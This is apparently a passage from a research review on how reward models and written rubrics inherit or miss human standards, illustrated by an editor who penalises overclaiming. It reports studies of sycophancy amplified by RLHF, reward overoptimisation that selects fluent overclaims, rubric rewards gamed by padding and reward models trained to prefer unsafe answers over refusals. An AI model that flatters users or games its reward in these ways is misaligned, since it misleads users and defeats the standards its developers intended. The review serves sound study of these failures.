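Developers can check what a set of choices is likely to teach before they train anything on it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without guessing the relevant features in advance. The method turns each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. For each pair, a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists down into recurring features, describes the difference using about four of its 32 features.

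Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it, for example as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it predicts where the feature appears in other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. A short list of readable features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reward models trained on the same choices averaged 0.766, so the features account for much, but not all, of what a reward model learns to predict.

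| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Anthropic's dataset | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Anthropic's dataset | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |
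| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Several of these features are relevant to the editor's rule, but none shows whether the doubts or the confidence were warranted. The method is poorly suited to finding that out. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical summary of a text is unlikely to capture whether the text is correct.

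The result for sustainability shows how a reward model could learn the wrong lesson. Three-quarters of the annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to include responses with diverse values, identify as centre or left-leaning, so they probably did not object to sustainability itself. Movva and colleagues think the subject was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could learn to penalise irrelevance, or it could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

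For the refusals, the researchers also measured the effect on a reward model. In the strongest cases, Arena voters overwhelmingly passed over a chatbot's correct refusal of a harmful request and chose another chatbot's response, which was often unsafe. A reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on Arena votes was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 strongest cases raised this to 46.2%. Performance on other subjects, such as mathematics, did not change significantly.

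This weakens the case that labels merely call up a standard the model already represents. Llama's pretraining had presumably taught it the idea that a chatbot should not help with crimes, yet after training on the votes the reward model scored far below chance. The researchers' method found the pattern in the votes, but the repair worked because they had already decided, by their own standard, which votes were wrong.

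Movva and colleagues also compared the features with the reasons that Community Alignment annotators gave for 5,000 choices. The reason matched at least one of the pair's active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. Annotators apparently tend to mention real differences between the responses. But an active feature indicates only that the responses differ in some way, so a match does not show that the difference caused the choice.

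### Moving to another dataset

Datasets can reward opposite things, which complicates any test of whether a reward model has learned something general. Flippant jokes, for example, help a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large models on a smaller model's preference labels, then tested them on other datasets for the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. With the ordinary method, the large models fell an average of 1.0 percentage point short of the ceiling on the original dataset and 6.4 points short on the others. Only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points came from using the smaller model's labels. The rest remained when the large models learned from the original labels.

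Some of these models may have learned patterns specific to one dataset. But the annotators of another dataset may also have wanted something different, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in several ways at once and that their tests do not separate the causes.

Penalising the network when its internal representation of a response drifted from the base model's improved transfer. In one case, this raised a student's lead over its teacher on a new dataset from 1.5 to 8.2 points. Ordinary training may therefore overwrite something useful in the base model. Yet Christian and colleagues found a striking difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method that also preserves the base model's abilities. They caution that only a more targeted experiment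 could show whether the method was responsible for the difference. If it was, protecting an inherited standard may also protect inherited biases.

### Looking inside the network

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested whether reward models internally represent six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze each trained model and fitted a simple classifier to the numbers the model computes just before its final score. If the classifier can separate correct answers from incorrect ones, for example, the model has presumably captured something about correctness.

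Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences but struggle to capture qualities such as harmlessness and correctness all at once. In the harder version of the test, which has three grades for each quality, the classifier for one Llama-based reward model was right about harmlessness 87.3% of the time and about correctness 51.5% of the time.

The results of the easier version, with two grades, are hard to interpret. None of the sixteen models exceeded 74.5% for correctness, and two quite different models scored exactly that. Several also scored exactly 90.9% for complexity. This would happen if the classifiers had learned only to guess the more common label. Even a successful classifier would show only that the network contains the information. The score might not depend on it, so a reward model could represent overclaiming accurately and still give the overclaim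 a higher score.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that contains a sparse autoencoder and computes its score as a weighted sum of the resulting features. Developers can look up how much each feature contributes to the score and change its weight. The features associated with human approval include one for calculations and programming and another for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. But a feature that detects talk about ethics is not a standard of ethical conduct, since an answer could activate it by mentioning privacy just before giving out someone's address.

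### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Further training can turn a small error in the score into a common fault in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this happens with sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Take a single prompt and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(score/β) over the agreeing answers the model starts with, and m₀ the same average over the corrections. With drift penalty β, fully optimised training gives

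new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁ / m₀

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If every agreeing answer has the same lead over every correction, the ratio is exp(lead/β), as it was for the editor's two paragraphs.

The effect of light training depends mainly on the average scores of agreeing answers and corrections, while the effect of heavy training depends on the highest scores. Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with users 20% of the time and corrects them otherwise. Its corrections all score 0, while 95% of its agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 5% score 1, so agreement has the lower average score. Light training (β = 1) reduces agreement from 20% to 15%, but heavy training (β = 0.1) raises it above 99% because the few agreeing answers that score 1 dominate.

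Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the score to choices between an agreeing answer and a correction. If those choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing it are positive. Agreement can therefore get the lower average score even if people slightly favor it in most comparisons, because they may strongly favor the correction in a few.

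To find out how often reward models have this bias, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

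So the reward models favoured the truth on most prompts, even though the user wanted to hear something else. But the study did not collect human choices between the same answers, so we can't tell whether the models judged better or worse than annotators would have. The origin of the bias is also uncertain. Shapira and colleagues attribute it to people's preferences. That follows in their idealised case of unlimited data, but real reward models also inherit preferences from their base models.

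The same uncertainty applies to length. Movva and colleagues adjusted for length because it affects choices in many datasets, and features resembling it emerged when they did not adjust. But the scores of Wu's reward model still correlated with length when label swaps had removed all information from the training data, so labels cannot be the only source of that correlation.

If a reward model ranks most answers correctly, a little optimisation may help and a lot may do harm. Suppose half of a chatbot's paragraphs about the drug trial are poor, 45% are careful and 5% are fluent overclaims. The reward model scores these 0, 1 and 1.5 respectively, so its only error is ranking the overclaims above the careful paragraphs. A developer has the chatbot write several paragraphs and keeps the highest-scoring one.

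| Paragraphs to choose from | Average score | Careful | Fluent overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 45% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 75% | 19% |
| 16 | 1.28 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 1.48 | 4% | 96% |

At first, selecting for a higher score mostly removes poor writing. Later it mostly selects overclaims, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect using a larger reward model in place of human judges. As optimisation continued, the score being optimised kept rising, while the larger model's score peaked and then fell.

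### A test of judging better than the labels

None of these experiments shows a reward model applying a standard better than the people whose choices trained it. A convincing test would start with annotators who systematically break the standard on some kind of pair, for example by usually choosing the fluent paragraph that overclaims instead of the careful one. Researchers would train a reward model on those choices and test it on new pairs of the same kind whose right answers do not depend on anyone's preferences. If the model usually scored the careful paragraph higher, it would have learned something that its training labels contradicted.

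Burns and colleagues' student models were more accurate than the labels they were trained on, but the errors in those labels came from small models rather than people. The unsupervised method also beat human labels, but it did not learn from them. The Arena reward model is closer to the required test because its voters systematically favoured unsafe answers, and the model learned to favour them too.

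Even a positive result could have another explanation. For example, the careful paragraphs might be longer, and the reward model might give longer text higher scores. Researchers could check by changing only the strength of a claim, such as by replacing "lowered" with "lowers". A language model could make such edits in bulk. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to replace a vague response with a more specific one of roughly the same length.

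The test should also vary the number of labels. Burns and colleagues' student models copied more errors as training went on, and the inherited values that Christian and colleagues measured faded as the number of comparisons grew. A reward model might follow the editor's rule after a few hundred of her picks and stop following it after a hundred thousand. If its accuracy on overclaims first rose and then fell, her picks probably elicited the standard before further training overwrote it.

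## Recovering unstated criteria from choices and comments

Training on too many of the editor's picks might overwrite her rule, but developers could try to write the rule down first. Even if she has never stated it in full, her picks and her comments on drafts are evidence of it, and a language model can turn either into a list of criteria in plain English. She can read and correct that list, unlike a reward model's weights.

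### From choices to a list of principles

A constitution is a list of written principles for judging or training a model. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts with the list and has a language model apply it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with choices that people have already made and looks for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them.

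A language model first reads one pair of responses at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and proposes rules of up to ten words that might explain the choice. Many of these rules mean nearly the same thing, so the researchers group similar ones and keep one from each group. A language model then applies every remaining rule to every pair and records whether the rule favours the first response, favours the second or does not apply. The researchers drop rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that do not help predict people's choices. They rank the others by the number of choices each predicts correctly minus the number it predicts incorrectly, and usually keep the top five.

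Under this test, the method would discard the editor's own rule, "Select the response that claims no more than its evidence shows." Suppose 40 of her 100 comparisons set a confident overclaim against a cautious paragraph, and she picks the overclaim in 28 of them. Her rule matches 12 of those choices and contradicts 28, for a net score of −16, while "Select the more confident response" scores 16.

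In the last step, a language model receives the list and predicts choices that were not used to make it. Findeis and colleagues tried this on AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. They used 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o matched the majority's choice 68.5% of the time with the list and 72.6% without it. The researchers had expected little improvement because GPT-4o's preferences already resembled people's, so they also tried reversing all the labels. The list then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.9% to 66.4%.

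That is a large gain, but it doesn't show that the list captured five separate criteria, because reversing GPT-4o's own verdicts without any list gave 72.3%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles opposed to a model's preferences can make it favour whatever it would normally reject. Their artificial data, built from three known rules such as preferring cats to dogs, provide better evidence that the lists can recover criteria. On these data, the lists raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 37.8% to 86.7%, although the researchers tested them on the same 30 pairs that had produced them.

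Some of the recovered principles are unflattering. The most accurate of six lists for people's original choices begins with a preference for redundant information, which hardly anyone would invoke as a standard. But the method encourages such wording. One of its two prompts describes the annotator as looking for bad responses and instructs the model to write rules that name a bad trait. The rule may also be on the list by chance. When a smaller model applied a nearly identical rule to all 648 comparisons, it found the rule relevant to about 47, and the rule was right in only 44.7% of those.

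Another rule, to select the response that "presents a definitive stance without nuance", is closer to the editor's case. It applied to 11.4% of 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and matched the voters' choices in 57.1% of those. In PRISM it matched 49.1%, no better than guessing. Findeis and colleagues point out that people may have been reacting against chatbots' needless hedging. They also warn that a principle can fit people's choices without having caused them, and that quite different lists of principles can fit equally well.

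A readable list still has an advantage over a reward model, because the editor could read the rule about definitive stances and reject it. Her rejection would be evidence that her picks had departed from her standard. Findeis and colleagues suggest that developers could then delete the rule or remove the comparisons that support it, but they worked from existing datasets and did not ask the annotators which principles they endorsed.

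### Why a list is not yet a decision rule

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles is incomplete without an executor, the model or rule that turns it into a verdict on a particular case. Suppose the principles are to be brief, be complete and use plain words, and a patient asks about the blood-pressure drug. One answer gives the result in two plain sentences. Another spends two technical paragraphs and adds the number of patients and the side effects. The first answer is briefer and plainer but less complete, so an executor is needed to decide which one is better.

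| Executor | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Short answer | It is briefer and plainer, so it wins by two votes to one |
| Priority vote, if "be complete" has the best record on past choices | Long answer | The most accurate principle that applies decides alone |
| LLM judge | Either | The judge might think that the patient needs to know the side effects, or that she wants a quick answer |

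Without the principle about plain words, the vote would be tied, and in Clifford and colleagues' experiments the first answer wins a tie. Adding "avoid needless words" to the list would give brevity another vote, even though nobody would care more about brevity than before.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses the word "discretion" for the freedom that principles leave an annotator when she chooses between two responses. If every principle favours the same response, she has nothing to decide. If the principles conflict, she has to decide which matters more. If none favours either response, the principles cannot explain her choice.

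One could try to learn the missing priorities from choices. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes an analysis that ranks principles by how often each one wins when two conflict, and the ranking can differ between datasets and annotators. But these counts also reflect people's biases. If annotators choose long answers because length looks thorough, completeness will rank above brevity for the wrong reason.

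Clifford and colleagues tested how much it matters which method is used to apply a list of principles. They used six language models to recover principles from three datasets of human choices, with up to 30 principles per list, then applied each list to new pairs of responses in several ways. With principles from the original method, an LLM judge and a majority vote picked the same response only 73.4% of the time. The judge matched people's choices in 64.5% of pairs and the vote in 60.7%.

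The judge's advantage may come from criteria missing from the list. An LLM judge can ignore a vague principle, add a missing one and settle conflicts using its own preferences, whereas a vote can only count the listed principles. GPT-4o did better on AlpacaEval without a list, which suggests that a judge's own preferences can account for much of its accuracy. The 64.5% therefore reflects both the list and the judge, not just the share of people's choices that the principles explain.

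Models also differ on which response a given principle favours. When two models both classed a principle as applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. A single model repeating the task gave the same answer 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that models interpret the same words differently, and the gap between these figures supports them. But a single model's answer changed in nearly a fifth of cases, even with the setting that minimises random variation, so much of the disagreement between models may be instability rather than a difference of interpretation.

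Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting mediocre ones. To rewrite a principle, they gave a language model pairs that the principle had got right and pairs it had got wrong. One principle on a refined list favours "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". This partly settles the conflict between completeness and brevity, although someone still has to decide when detail is excessive.

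| Measure | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge and majority vote agree | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| LLM judge matches people's choices | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches people's choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Different models agree on what a principle favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

The judge improved by only one point, but the vote improved enough to nearly match it. This is useful because anyone can check a vote by counting, and the result now depends less on the judge's unstated preferences. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows a similar remedy from American law. It rewrites ambiguous rules and adds instructions on how to interpret them, and reports promising early results for both methods.

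Better wording does not guarantee that the list is the right one. Two models produced very different lists of principles from the same PRISM conversations. One list favoured understanding the user's concern and attending to relationships, while the other favoured practical advice about cash flow and not mentioning earlier failures with a recipe. An LLM judge applying these lists matched people's choices in 65.7% and 66.0% of new pairs, respectively. Both lists may describe real patterns, or the judge may have made little use of either, since a principle about cash flow can't decide many conversations. The accuracy figures do not show which list, if either, the annotators would recognise as their own.

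### From comments to a rubric

Comments are more direct evidence of standards than choices, because people invoke standards when they criticise a draft. A reviewer who writes "Citation needed!" beside a sentence has named a fault that anyone can check for by reading the sentence. The comment is useful even if the reviewer can't explain what drew her attention to the fault.

In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) use such comments to learn a rubric, a list of written criteria for judging a text. A language model first infers criteria from the comments that reviewers attached to passages in a set of documents. Each criterion describes when a reviewer objects, what she objects to and which similar cases the criterion does not cover, with examples from her comments.

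The model then receives a passage that the reviewer marked and uses the rubric to predict her comment. An LLM judge compares the prediction with the real comment and scores it from 0 to 10 on whether it raises the same concern at the same level of detail. Suppose she marked "the drug lowers blood pressure" and wrote that a trial of forty patients cannot show this, but the model predicted a request for a citation. The prediction would get a low score, which might lead to a new criterion about general claims from small trials.

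The model uses misses like this one to revise its criteria. For every passage, it receives the real comment, its own prediction, the judge's explanation and the criteria behind the prediction. It can then narrow a criterion that it applied too widely, split one that covers two concerns or add one that is missing. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that predicts best on a second set of documents and test it on a third.

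| Task | Source of the comments | No rubric | First rubric | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | A human reviewer | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays by language learners | Existing feedback on the essays | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical conversations | A language model following existing rubrics | 6.62 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Six kinds of expert writing (average) | A language model following existing rubrics | 1.41 | 3.91 | 4.15 |
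| All nine tasks (average) | | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

The average score rose by about two points, with most of the gain coming from the first rubric rather than the revisions. Scores rose by an average of 2.4 points on the seven tasks with synthetic comments, compared with 0.6 on the other two. The 0.42-point increase on research proposals could easily be chance, because scores there had a standard deviation of 0.57 across five runs without a rubric, and the test covered only 43 comments on three documents. The gain on essays was also modest, but it was several times larger than the variation between runs.

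For the synthetic tasks, a language model wrote the documents and then commented on them according to an existing rubric. This makes the tasks easier, because a consistent set of criteria produced the comments. It also lets researchers compare the criteria the method recovers with the originals. On the six kinds of expert writing, an LLM judge gave the revised rubrics an average of 9.2 out of 10 for covering the original criteria and 7.8 for avoiding inappropriate ones. So comments can reveal a set of standards if the commenter follows it. A human reviewer who applies her criteria unevenly is a harder case, and the research proposals are the closest test of it.

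The scores need some caution because in the main experiments Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the predicted comments and judged them, and a model may score comments that resemble its own more highly. Yoshida and colleagues therefore had two other models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GPT-5.4, write the predictions for three of the tasks, with Gemini still as judge. Revised rubrics raised the average score from 2.16 to 3.69 for DeepSeek and from 2.12 to 3.52 for GPT-5.4, so bias towards Gemini's own writing cannot explain the whole gain. However, all three tasks were synthetic, and the researchers say they still need to check how well the judge agrees with people.

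The rubrics also helped correct drafts. A language model revised deliberately poor documents over three rounds, and the researchers counted how many more of the original criteria each document met. The average increase was 3.41 criteria without a rubric and 4.30 with a revised one. If the aim is to improve writing, this is a better test than predicting comments because it measures whether the document meets the standard rather than whether a model can imitate the reviewer.

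### What a comment does and does not show

One criterion in the rubric for research proposals is close to the editor's rule. It requires a neutral scientific tone rather than "marketing" words such as "groundbreaking". One example is a reviewer's comment on a student's description of earlier research: "How can it be overwhelmingly promising while showing much difficulty?" The reviewer seems to be complaining that the evidence does not support the claim, but the comment appears under tone in the rubric. A student could satisfy this criterion and still overclaim, for example by writing "the drug lowers blood pressure" when the evidence is too weak to show it.

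A person who objects to "overwhelmingly" in a passage may dislike strong wording or may think the claim goes beyond its evidence. The distinction matters little for predicting comments on similar passages, because both standards lead to the same objection. To separate them, researchers would need passages that are plainly worded but go beyond their evidence, and passages that use strong words with good reason. Comments can give a reason, which choices do not, but a short reason can still fit several standards.

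The method also aims to reproduce what the reviewer says, whether or not she is right. Its instructions describe the rubric as a summary of what the comments "chose to say", "not a normative checklist". If the reviewer demands a citation for something that needs none, a perfect prediction repeats her mistake. If a passage has two faults and she mentions one, a prediction that names the other gets a low score. A rubric learned this way can therefore copy her oversights and habits, much as a reward model copies an editor's picks.

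The model is also limited because it receives only passages that the reviewer has already marked, so it is never required to predict whether she would object at all. She may have left a passage unmarked because she approved of it, missed its fault or was too busy to comment. Missing citations are quick to notice and point out, whereas checking a claim about a trial may take an hour. The rubric will therefore contain more about citations than about overclaiming, even if she considers overclaiming the worse fault. Researchers could ask her whether she accepts a sample of the passages she left unmarked.

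Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, draw a much stronger conclusion from what people leave unmentioned. They ask people to choose between two options and say which features mattered, then assume that the unmentioned features were irrelevant to the choice. For each unmentioned feature, they create a new training pair by swapping its values between the two options and keeping the original choice.

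Suppose the editor picks a short paragraph that overclaims over a long one that is well supported, and comments only that it is shorter. Let l be the value that a reward puts on shortness, and s the value that it puts on support. The original pair gives her choice a lead of l − s. The method adds an invented pair in which a short, well-supported paragraph beats a long overclaim, with a lead of l + s. The loss for the two pairs together is

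log(1 + exp(−(l − s))) + log(1 + exp(−(l + s)))

For any value of l, this is smallest when s is zero. The original pair alone would have pushed s below zero, and the learned reward would have favoured overclaims, so her comment helps somewhat. But the method treats her silence about evidence as indifference, so the learned reward ignores the standard.

In Peng and colleagues' experiments, this assumption helped a reward model learn from fewer comparisons. In their study with people, the researchers told participants which features to value in an imaginary mushroom-choosing task. Those participants had a complete list of what mattered, so a feature they didn't mention was probably irrelevant. An annotator who reads a chatbot's answer has no such list and may leave out a feature because she never thought of it.

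If researchers collected both choices and comments from the same person, they could use each to correct the other. For example, if the editor picks the confident paragraph and then marks an overclaim in it, developers can ask her about that specific case.

Existing data rarely contain such conflicts. Findeis and colleagues had only choices, while Yoshida and colleagues had only comments. The annotators in Community Alignment gave reasons for their choices, but people explaining a choice usually look for points in its favour. A simple change would be to ask annotators for the worst fault in the response they picked.

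## Stating standards in words and scoring against them

Developers could ask the editor to state her standards instead of inferring them from her picks and comments. She would list what a paragraph about a drug trial should do, a language model would mark each paragraph against the list, and the marks would become the reward. Her picks would not affect the reward, so her weakness for confident prose could not enter it through them. But people often cannot write such a list until they have judged some examples.

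### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine industry developers as they wrote criteria for a language model's output. The researchers supplied the model's task, which was to list the named entities, such as companies, in 100 tweets. A tool suggested criteria, the developers marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool then selected automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

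Five of the nine wanted new criteria when they came across a new kind of mistake, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had at first required every item on a list to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the lists varied, both decided to require it only of most items. Shankar and colleagues call such changes "criteria drift". They argue that people need criteria to grade but discover their criteria by grading, so nobody can settle a complete list beforehand.

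Some of this drift looks like discovery, because several developers realised they needed to go back and change earlier marks, which suggests they thought those marks had been wrong. The change over proper nouns is harder to interpret. The two developers may have realised that a list with one stray item was still useful, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. One of them also said twice that a bad mark was there only for consistency with earlier marks, so the record looks more consistent than the judgement behind it.

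*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written before and after seeing any output. Experts in nutrition and in maths teaching, lay people who had sought such experts' help, and five language models all wrote criteria for three tasks in a field, first from the prompt alone and then with a response in front of them. The criteria drifted again, and in the second stage all three groups wrote criteria about features present in the response.

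The experts often wrote their criteria as soon as they read the prompt. This suggests that people who know a field bring standards to it, and that examples matter more to people who don't. Experts also added criteria in response to errors, and lay users did so in response to gaps, but the language models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone could produce criteria that fit a flawed response and reinforce its errors.

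Giving two groups of editors different examples would test more cleanly whether examples help editors discover their standards or influence what those standards are. One group would read twenty paragraphs that overclaim, and the other would read twenty that bury a clear result in qualifications. The first group would probably write rules against overclaiming and the second rules against hedging. The groups would then exchange examples. If they ended up with the same rules, the examples had helped them find standards they shared, but if each group kept its original list, the examples had shaped it.

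### Asking people to reflect

A longer conversation might get past both first reactions and slogans. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A GPT-4-based interviewer then asked what ChatGPT should consider when replying. If someone answered with a slogan, the interviewer could ask what good the slogan was meant to protect, when the person had lived by that value, or whom they admired for it.

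The interviewer turned the person's answers into a "values card", a short, editable list of what to pay attention to in such a choice. Cards are more exact than words like "honesty". One sample card, "Epistemic Humility", begins "Qualify my statements to reflect the strength of evidence behind them", which is almost the editor's rule. Another, "Embodied Authenticity", is about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Two people who both endorse honesty could each hold a different one of these values and disagree about the paragraphs on the drug trial.

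The researchers then compared the values by having GPT-4 write stories about people who moved from one value to another and asking participants whether the person had become wiser. A new value counts as wiser in some context if it clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it against other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one there. Where a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew a link from the old value to the new one. For instance, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints.

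The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. If people judge value A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, the first judgement also counts in favour of C. A vote on each value separately would lose that information.

The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. The links contained only one small cycle. Participants endorsed cards from the other two requests as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%), so the values were not tied to a single case. On the abortion question, the researchers followed one value from a woman who had considered having an abortion. It rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find expertise, though it is a single example.

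The votes are weaker evidence than the agreement suggests. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who say yes may only be agreeing that the story is well told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. One could test this by showing other participants a story in which someone moves from the "wiser" value to the other one. If they approved of that change too, the votes would reflect how the stories were written rather than which value is wiser.

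Other projects have asked the public for rules directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's, and Anthropic trained a model on the rules that won broad support. Klingefjord and colleagues object that seeking broad support favours vague statements. One of the resulting rules was "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which everyone can accept because it leaves open which qualities are good.

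In 2025 OpenAI instead had more than 1,000 people worldwide rank answers to contested requests. It compared the rankings with its published guidelines, found that they largely agreed, and changed some guidelines where they did not. Rankings of particular answers are less vague than rules, but they are still reports and have the same faults as other reports.

### From written principles to a reward

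Training methods first used written principles through comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a list of principles. A model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, replacing crowdworkers' choices about harmlessness, and a reward model learned from those comparisons in the usual way. The reward was still a single score that did not show which principle had determined a comparison.

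A reward model can also receive the standard as part of its input. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained one that reads a written criterion along with the request and the response, so the same response can score well for brevity and badly for completeness. Stating the criterion removes one kind of hidden context. Leaving ties aside, the model's judgments matched people's in 73.7% of test pairs, which included images, audio and video as well as text. To build the test, the researchers discarded 23% of the examples because the written criteria were invalid, and then 15% because annotators' preferences conflicted even when they were applying the same criterion.

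More recent methods use rubrics. An LLM judge marks whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = (total weight of criteria met) / (total of all positive weights)

A criterion can also have a negative weight, which lowers the reward of any response that does what the criterion describes.

Suppose the editor writes three criteria for a paragraph about the trial. Paragraph A reads: "This trial of forty patients shows that the drug lowers blood pressure in everyone who takes it. A larger trial might find otherwise, but doctors need not wait for one." Paragraph B reads: "Blood pressure fell in the forty patients who took the drug. We do not know whether it would fall in other people."

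| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of patients | 3 | Met | Met |
| Says that a larger trial might find otherwise | 3 | Met | Not met |
| States the result in plain words | 2 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 8/8 = 1.00 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

A meets every criterion but breaks the rule the criteria were supposed to serve. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, fully optimised training would turn A's lead over B into odds of more than 40 to 1 in favour of A. A lenient judge might accept B's last sentence as meeting the second criterion, but that would only produce a tie.

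The obvious fix is to add the rule itself, "Claims no more than the trial supports", as a criterion with weight w. A then scores 8/(8 + w) and B scores (5 + w)/(8 + w), so B wins only if w is greater than 3. With a weight of 2, A still wins by 0.80 to 0.70, even though the rubric now includes the standard that A breaks. The new criterion also leaves the judge to decide how much a trial of forty patients supports, which is the hard part.

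### Adding criteria during training

People are unlikely to think of paragraph A before a model writes it, so Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria during training. They start with human-written rubrics, which in their data average 10 criteria for everyday requests and 18 for scientific ones. At each step, a language model compares responses from the model in training with responses from an earlier version. It turns important differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, about eight per request.

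They also prove a limit on the harm from missing criteria. The direction in which the rubric pushes the model can differ from the right direction by at most an amount proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. But the proof assumes that there is a true list of criteria with true weights and that the grader applies the criteria correctly. If people's criteria change as they grade, the true list may not be fixed.

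The experiments used Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. AlpacaEval measures how often an LLM judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, and its second version estimates the result for answers of equal length. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
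| None (the original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| One overall mark from an LLM judge | 42.2% | 26.9% | 34.5% |
| Rubrics written by a language model | 39.5% | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| Rubrics written by people, with criteria added in training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

The added criteria helped in every column, but adjusting for length removes most of the gain on AlpacaEval. The full method beat the original model by 25 points before the adjustment and by about 2 after it. Human-written rubrics alone gained 16 points before the adjustment and none after it. This is probably because a long answer has more chances to meet criteria, and few criteria penalise padding. In a chemistry example from Rezaei and colleagues, a response gets full marks for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, even if it adds an irrelevant remark about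 acid solubility. The gain on GPQA from adding criteria is also small, about four of the test's 198 questions.

Penalising faults seems to work better than rewarding further merits. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write video scripts. Their training method compares several responses to the same request, so a criterion that all of them fully meet adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect. They replaced only such criteria with new ones. The average score was 72.0 out of 100 with a fixed rubric, 74.0 when the new criteria described merits, and 75.8 when they described flaws in some of the current scripts.

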